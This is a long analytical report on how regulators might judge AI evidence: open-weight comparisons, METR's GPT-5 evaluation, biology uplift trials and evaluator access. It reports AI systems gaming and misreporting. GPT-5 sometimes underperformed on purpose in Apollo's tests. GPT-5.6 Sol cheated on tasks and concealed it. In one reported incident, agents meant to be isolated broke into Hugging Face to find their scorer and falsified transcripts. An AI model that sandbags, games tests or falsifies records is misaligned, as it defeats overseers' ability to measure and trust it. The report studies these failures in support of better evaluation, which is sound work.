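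Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so it may be easier to run or retrain than a bigger model with the same scores. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

The results also would not have helped much with an EU exemption, because a model three points behind o3 on professional hacking puzzles was not obviously far behind the frontier in August 2025. A model can add little to the available risk because several others are about as capable, and in that case all of them may be close to the frontier.

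### How long the comparison holds

OpenAI's main open-weight comparison was at first DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI found them good enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance in biology. The case that gpt-oss added little risk would have been weaker a few weeks earlier, before those models were released.

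The comparison has probably become more favourable to gpt-oss since then, because an attacker choosing a free model in late 2026 has little reason to prefer it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

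The claim about absolute risk does not get stronger over time. New competing models do not reduce what gpt-oss can do, and better tools or cheaper training could increase it. The study's assumptions also exclude some ways this could happen, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

A developer releasing a new model would need a new comparison, and passing it would depend on which open models were available at the time. In August 2025, adding little to the available open models meant being roughly as capable as Kimi K2. By mid-2026, it could mean matching GLM-5.2, which was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same gradual drift that Alaga and Chen worry about, and also ask developers to consider absolute risk.

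The Code of Practice uses a similar comparison to exempt some models from its security commitment, which covers protection against theft. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It would be a much weaker reason to skip dangerous-capability tests, since the free model may itself be dangerous.

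## METR's finding on GPT-5 and models that underperform on purpose

A model may also score badly on purpose. The nonprofit METR had to consider this in August 2025, when it assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could do enough work by itself to create a risk of catastrophe. METR concluded that GPT-5 probably could not, and it set out the assumptions it had to make, including that the model had not deliberately underperformed. That makes the case a useful public example of an outside evaluator reaching a negative conclusion.

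### The dangers METR considered

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR spent three weeks evaluating the model for three dangers. The first was that GPT-5 might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, which could cause or worsen many other risks. The second was that it might be capable of rogue replication, meaning that it could obtain the resources it needed to run independently of people and keep them from shutting it down. The third was that it might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work.

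METR tentatively judged all three unlikely and expected them to remain so after one more improvement about as large as the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It wanted that margin because these dangers can arise inside a company before release, or if someone steals the model. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it received GPT-5.

METR assessed only risks from GPT-5's autonomy. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, so METR's conclusion alone could not have supported an EU exemption.

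### Measuring ability in hours

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. OpenAI reports a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes.

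The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*].

In a later report, METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which implies a *b* of about 0.83. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon, including about 26% of eight-hour tasks and 14% of 20-hour tasks. These percentages are extrapolations, because METR has very few tasks of that length. GPT-5 failed every attempt at two tasks that would take a programmer more than 20 hours.

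Some failures don't reflect the model's ability because the task itself is broken. METR checked for this by classifying GPT-5's failures. For at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, METR was confident that the cause was a real lack of ability.

### How long a horizon would be worrying

OpenAI's system card does not say what time horizon would have concerned METR. METR came closer to giving a figure in November 2025, when it evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wrote that a horizon of 20 hours would still be below what it considered necessary for catastrophic risk through rogue replication or the automation of AI research. GPT-5's horizon was about a ninth of that.

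The argument for 20 hours is based on the time people would still have to spend checking the AI's code. If checking took a tenth of the time researchers used to spend on the whole job, they could work at most ten times faster, even if the AI did everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires an AI that can do almost all the engineering with very little checking, and a model that fails half of its 20-hour tasks is not reliable enough for that.

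METR argued that rogue replication would require a model to manage complex operations while police and fraud investigators were looking for it. It also noted that agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated the benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what the models could do in practice.

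This reasoning seems sound, but it relies on experience with earlier models, which may be a poor guide to later ones. METR extrapolated its trend and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computation could make the forecast wrong.

### What OpenAI had to vouch for

METR could test GPT-5 but had not watched OpenAI train it. METR needed information from OpenAI to rule out some possible explanations for a low score, so it sent the company a list of questions. OpenAI's system card summarises the assumptions and the answers.

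| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained GPT-5 to disguise its reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not far better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotage | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the model's training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor |
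| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no method or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

OpenAI's answers to METR's questions about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But when METR asked similar questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assumed OpenAI's answers were true without independently verifying them.

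OpenAI was selling GPT-5 as its best model, so it had little to gain from a low score. A regulator would have more reason to check such answers from a provider seeking an exemption. It would need to take particular care with the first row of the table, which covers both what the company did to the model and what the model might do by itself.

### Signs that GPT-5 recognised the tests

METR also read some of the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while it worked. OpenAI reports that METR used another model to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If that reviewer could spot every case and the runs were independent, the sandbagging rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the reviewer was not perfect, and it could only find sandbagging that left some sign in the text.

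When people read the reasoning themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and occasionally changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. In one run it identified the exact METR task, but in others it named the wrong test or organisation.

A model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform on it, and may even try harder, as students usually do in exams. But this recognition removes one reason to trust a low score, because a model that could not tell tests from ordinary work would find it hard to underperform only on tests.

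Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found more direct evidence. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo designed its scenarios to provoke deception, so the results do not show how often GPT-5 would do this in ordinary use. METR's software tasks also gave the model no such obvious motive. Still, Apollo's results make it harder to argue that GPT-5 would never underperform on purpose.

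Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. However, GPT-5 was less likely to mention being evaluated in the runs where it acted covertly. OpenAI's system card treats this correlation as some evidence that the model partly adjusts its behaviour to whether it thinks it is being tested. Part of the improvement over o3 may therefore have occurred because GPT-5 recognised the tests.

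### Why a low score proves less about a more capable model

A model has to be fairly capable to sandbag well. It must recognise the test, have some reason to do badly and avoid detection. As models improve, they become more likely both to have dangerous abilities and to be able to hide them. A model that lacks a dangerous ability scores low whether or not it tries, so the reliability of a low score depends on how likely the model would be to sandbag if it had the ability.

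A clean result on a test with a 90% detection rate lowers the chance that a model has a dangerous ability from 50% to 9%, but only if the model tries. If half of the models with the ability would hide it successfully, the test catches only 45% of the models that have it, and the chance after a clean result is 35%. Running the same test ten times as often would not help much, because the models hiding the ability would keep doing so.

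Monitoring a model's reasoning can restore some of the lost confidence. METR found that a monitor based on GPT-5 caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it caught the same share of real cases, the regulator's 35% would fall to about 13%, but if it caught only 20%, the figure would fall to 31%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a model that is good at sandbagging, because the known examples are artificial or come from models that people caught.

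In an auditing exercise published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, evaluators often failed to tell underperforming models from honest ones.

OpenAI puts sandbagging in a "research category", which means it does not meet the company's criteria for a fully tracked danger but needs to be studied now. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 still lists it that way. METR was fairly confident about GPT-5 but expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached worrying levels, perhaps including further training to draw out their abilities.

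Sandbagging casts doubt only on low scores, which are the kind of evidence that an exemption needs.

### The case that weaker models are trying

The usual reply is that current or recent models are too unreliable to sandbag in sophisticated ways. METR made this case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. Its 80% horizon was probably below two hours, so it would often make mistakes on longer tasks. Such a model would struggle to sandbag convincingly and consistently across a large and varied set of tests.

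METR's results also matched other evidence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly better than GPT-5 on METR's tasks, on other benchmarks and in the evaluators' own impressions, and the improvement was about what OpenAI had expected from the way performance grows with computation. To produce this pattern by underperforming on purpose, the model would have had to hold back by a similar amount nearly everywhere. METR knew of no case in which similar models, despite wide use, had tried to hide general programming or machine-learning skills.

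An experiment by METR also provides some support. METR studied models on questions they could answer only by using a clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the written reasoning. This suggests that it is difficult for models to do complicated thinking without leaving traces, although these models were not trying to conceal an ability.

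METR called its own evidence weak. It had the reasoning for only 81 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, some of them from an earlier version of the model. Its monitor flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. METR also said it might not have found direct evidence of sandbagging even if the model had been doing it.

The reply is much stronger for Harbour, the hypothetical translation model, which loses track of any task longer than a few steps. Harbour could give a wrong answer on purpose, but it is hard to see how it could do so consistently across hundreds of different tests. If its scores also matched those of its publisher's smaller models, a regulator would have good reason to trust them. The same argument would be circular for a model near the frontier, because the only evidence that the model was too weak to fake low scores would be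 the low scores themselves.

### Where time horizons stand in late 2026

GPT-5's result is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

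| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gives a horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's. This may underestimate the model, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for the stronger models that came out in the autumn.

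METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research. It could not rely on its own measurement, so it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. This conclusion therefore depended more on the developer's evidence than METR's negative conclusion about GPT-5 had, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was much more capable.

GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, because it suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour, like a low score, could then be either genuine or faked, and METR thought evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

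### Agents that went looking for the scorer

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their cybersecurity test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

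These agents were trying to raise their scores, so this was not sandbagging. But it undermines several assumptions evaluators usually make. OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated the agents, so a test's design may not accurately describe the conditions in which a model took it. The agents also did a lot of work to find out what the evaluators would look at, and a model trying to appear weak could use the same information.

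The test records were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Evaluators check such transcripts for sandbagging, so they need a way to confirm that the transcripts are accurate before they can rely on finding nothing suspicious in them.

Many of the agents involved had received tasks that an unintended fault in the test had made impossible. The evaluators would have learned nothing about an agent's ability from an honest failure on one of those tasks. Anyone who presents repeated failures as evidence of inability should therefore be able to show that a person or another model can solve the tasks.

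### Evaluators inside the companies

The July incident strengthened the case for letting outsiders watch models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier. It also lists models' awareness of being evaluated as a reason that tests shortly before release are not enough.

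On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Сизов (2026) reports in Ukrainian, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

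METR had been working at Anthropic since August on the separate question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The estimate measures model progress rather than researchers' speed, so it can't be compared directly with the tenfold speed-up METR considered for GPT-5.

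METR's access let it disagree with Anthropic on a point that outsiders could hardly have judged. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can check very little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described for the embedded team. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to trust its judgement about the reasons for them.

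OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

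The pilot could still test some of what METR had to take on trust in 2025. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Those questions are close to the first two of OpenAI's assurances in the table. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

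This evidence concerns how models behave more than what they can do. If the evaluators found no sign that training rewards deception, a low score on a hacking or biology test would be more believable, but someone would still have to run that test well. The evaluators also see only what is within the scope they agreed with OpenAI.

According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can report what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A regulator reading the report would then know that evidence was missing, but not whether it pointed towards safety or danger.

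## The 2026 laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

A model's test scores do not show how much it would help someone, because that person has to understand the advice, notice mistakes and carry out the work. Scores are an especially poor guide in biology, where the work takes manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to measure this help in a laboratory. The researchers gave half of a group of beginners access to the best AI models of mid-2025 and found no significant difference between the two halves in how many people completed the main tasks.

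Only nine people completed the main tasks, too few to distinguish a model that gives no help from one that doubles a beginner's chances. A developer seeking an exemption could still easily quote the finding of no significant uplift.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological sciences. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main outcome was success at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues call these three tasks the core sequence because making a virus from scratch requires all of them.

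A computer program run by an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, starting with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group. After that they worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and could read online forums but not post questions.

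To limit bias, the researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the sessions had ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They made that change before learning who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group.

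The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

### Four completions against five

Four people with AI models completed the core sequence, and five people without them did. The published percentages correspond to these head counts:

| Task | Internet alone (76 people) | Internet and AI models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates | P |
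|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. None of these values is below the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. The first figure means that chance alone would produce such a result about three times in four, not that there is a 76% chance that the models had no effect.

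The cell culture result very nearly reached statistical significance. The researchers had registered a different test but replaced it, before seeing the group assignments, because it works badly when successes are rare. In its simplest form, the original test would have given a P of about 0.04 for cell culture. The new test was the better choice for the core sequence, but the claim of "no significant difference on any task" depends partly on that choice.

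The core result is also very sensitive to individuals, and Active Site acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result." If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, and the models would have appeared slightly helpful.

### What nine completions can rule out

If the models made no difference, each of the nine completions was about equally likely to come from either group, but if they doubled a person's chances, each was about twice as likely to come from the group with access to the models. Telling these two cases apart is a bit like judging from nine tosses whether a coin is fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time.

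Four heads would be an ordinary result for the fair coin, but the biased coin would also give four heads or fewer about 14% of the time. A regulator who considered only two possibilities, no effect and a doubling, and initially thought them equally likely should still put the chance of a doubling at about 29%.

The trial is much better evidence against very large effects. If the models had made completion five times as likely, there would have been less than a 1% chance of seeing four or fewer of the nine completions in their group. This calculation follows Bukkapatnam and Karuturi in assuming that the danger is present. At the usual 5% error rate, the nine completions rule out an increase of about threefold or more, but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues, using a different method, report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of success rates, so the models could have cut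 the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. A rise of 6.9 points would more than double the 6.6% completion rate without AI. Among 1,000 beginners with the same laboratory and the same eight weeks, the expected number of completions would rise from 66 to about 135.

The trial had less statistical power than planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot work had suggested. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18.4% and 11.8% did.

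The low completion rates greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result, so even twice as many completions as the internet group would not have been significant.

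More participants would help, but detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take roughly 500 people, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take more than 2,000. Making the tasks easier or the trial longer would be far more efficient than adding participants. If 30% of the internet group could finish, about 70 people in total would be enough to detect a doubling. Future trials probably need larger pilots more than very large samples, because a pilot can show whether enough people will finish for the result to be informative.

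### A pooled estimate that fits both stories

The individual tasks provide more information, because many more people completed at least one of them. Hong and colleagues combined all five in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. For the core sequence, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

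The estimated probability that the models gave some benefit is 85.5%, which leaves 14.5% for no effect or a harmful one. Judging from the width of the interval, the probability that they more than doubled a beginner's success on a typical task is roughly 13%. The data therefore support the claim that the models didn't help about as well as the claim that they more than doubled success, and a modest benefit is more likely than either.

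The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a registered result. It also relies partly on results from easier tasks. A benefit in cell culture, where more than half of each group succeeded, may be little evidence of a benefit in the hardest steps.

The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people appear at every step, and someone in the model group who starts well counts in its favour repeatedly.

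The cell culture result is stronger. Participants with access to models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Even this result is only suggestive, because leaving out people who dropped out can introduce bias and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. In a longer trial, the model group might have turned its lead into more completions, or the internet group might have caught up.

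Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. That conclusion seems fair if "substantially" means threefold, but a regulator who would worry about a doubling could not accept it. Hong and colleagues also call the trial underpowered and advise against using it as a worst-case estimate. Active Site says more cautiously that the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

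### When the advice was wrong

The most popular explanation for the trial's result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this view. If a lack of hands-on skill held people back, a model that provides more knowledge might not help much, and the null result could hold for years.

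Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different problem. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a part of molecular cloning that people could work out entirely on a computer before starting lab work.

Notebooks showed that only 29 of the 77 people with models had used a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had instead counted the 56 people who requested the right materials, many of whom had also requested wrong ones. That put the success rate at 21% and made the bench work look like the main obstacle.

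The bad advice had often come from the models, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group against 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that part of the null result came from faults that developers have since fixed.

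Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the size of the change is unknown. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to argue that the 2025 result applies to newer models.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience is a lasting safeguard. They argue that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial partly supports this. Across both groups, 95 of 153 beginners succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks without a teacher. Only 26 succeeded at molecular cloning and 23 at virus production, so either some skills were harder to learn or they depended on decisions that beginners and models got wrong.

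### Did the trial correct exaggerated fears?

By early 2025, AI models had scored very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that the laboratory result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from such scores.

Forecasts made before the results came out support him. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

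The forecast for the model group was clearly too high. With four completions among 77 people, a true rate of 27% is very implausible, and even 13% is doubtful. But the forecast that models would help people succeed 2.25 times as often lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore showed that experts had overestimated what beginners could do with AI in eight weeks, but it gave much weaker evidence that they had overestimated how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

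The forecasters seem to have taken the result as mildly reassuring. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This revision seems about the right size. The trial corrected the inference that a high score on written questions means a high success rate in the laboratory. The reanalysis complicates that correction, though, because the models also failed at computer tasks that their scores suggested they should handle well. A better model could close that part of the gap without anyone becoming more skilled at laboratory work.

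A computer-based study published the same month found that models helped beginners a great deal with written biology tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), written at the University of Virginia, interprets that study and the trial together as a sign that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It then considers a beginner who uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In that case, the trial's evidence about beginners' poor laboratory technique would hardly matter, while its evidence about bad advice from models would still have mattered in 2025 but may not now.

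### Whether beginners are the right people to study

Some critics object that the trial should have studied people with scientific training instead of beginners. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientifically trained members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained people are also likely to benefit from a model earlier than beginners, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Experts may therefore have had dangerous help for years before a trial finds that beginners succeed.

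The trial's records give this objection some indirect support. A trained molecular biologist would probably have spotted many of the flawed cloning plans before wasting weeks on them. So the model could have been quite useful to someone who needed help with one difficult step, even if it was nearly useless to a beginner.

The trial provides almost no direct evidence on whether experts gain more from the models. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more in cell culture, but nearly all the participants had very little experience. There were too few successes on the harder tasks to repeat the comparison.

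Beginners are also worth studying. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, a country of 100 million would have about 100 such people, but the expected number among its 100,000 trained biologists would be only 0.1. Intent is probably not spread that evenly, but the difference in numbers is large enough to matter. Five people in the trial also completed all the core tasks without AI. This suggests that beginners have some relevant ability without AI, but it does not mean that these five could have made a weapon, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

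Studies of experts would need a different measure of success. If 60% of experts can already complete a task, a model cannot double that rate, but it might save them months or let them attempt something harder. Righetti argues in a METR post that such studies are essential but will be much more difficult, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. A regulator can infer almost nothing about how much models help experts from a null result in beginners.

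### The distance from this trial to an exemption

The trial measured the average effect of a set of models on beginners with about four hours of training in using them, but a provider seeking an exemption would have to make a claim about one model and everyone who might misuse it.

The trial gives no result for any single model because participants could switch among three companies' products. A provider whose model is clearly worse at biology than all of them could still use the trial. If the whole set did not triple a beginner's completion rate, a weaker model probably would not either. Harbour, the invented translation model, might qualify if its publisher tested it on biology. The trial would then provide a rough upper limit on how much Harbour helps beginners, although Harbour's low test scores would be the main evidence.

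A provider of a newer, stronger model could not argue this way. Four frontier models came out during the trial, according to the METR post, and the paper appeared about six months after the last session.

The average participant may also have got much less from the models than a determined attacker would, a human version of the elicitation gap. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, which counts against the idea that more use alone would have helped. But their estimate is very uncertain, and the heavier users may not have used the models well. People have also had more practice with models since 2025.

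The models' developers did not treat the result as grounds for a broad exemption. OpenAI, for example, had begun treating GPT-5 as High in biology before the trial ended. Under the EU's rules, inconclusive evidence counts against the provider, and the trial neither showed nor ruled out a doubling. It also provides no evidence about cyberattacks or loss of control.

Repeating the trial for a particular model would be expensive, but not out of proportion to the cost of training one. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post. That is about a quarter of Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the computing cost of reaching the European threshold. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing another model in the same trial would add fairly little. Time and staff were larger obstacles, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

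Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker written tests in between. If a trial found a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. He notes that this works only for releases the developer can reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

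## Uplift studies from the null results of 2024 to the large effects of 2026

Several other studies have measured how much AI models help people with dangerous biology, and their results seem to conflict. Two studies from January 2024 found no statistically significant uplift. Another study, published eight days after the laboratory trial, found that models roughly quadrupled beginners' odds of getting a biology task right. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the type of task seems to matter at least as much.

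### RAND's attack-planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. The researchers used two models, which they did not name. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

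Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.64), and no plan came near 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that models "as of summer 2023" could not yet help people plan a biological attack. They added that they had not measured how far the models were from being able to help.

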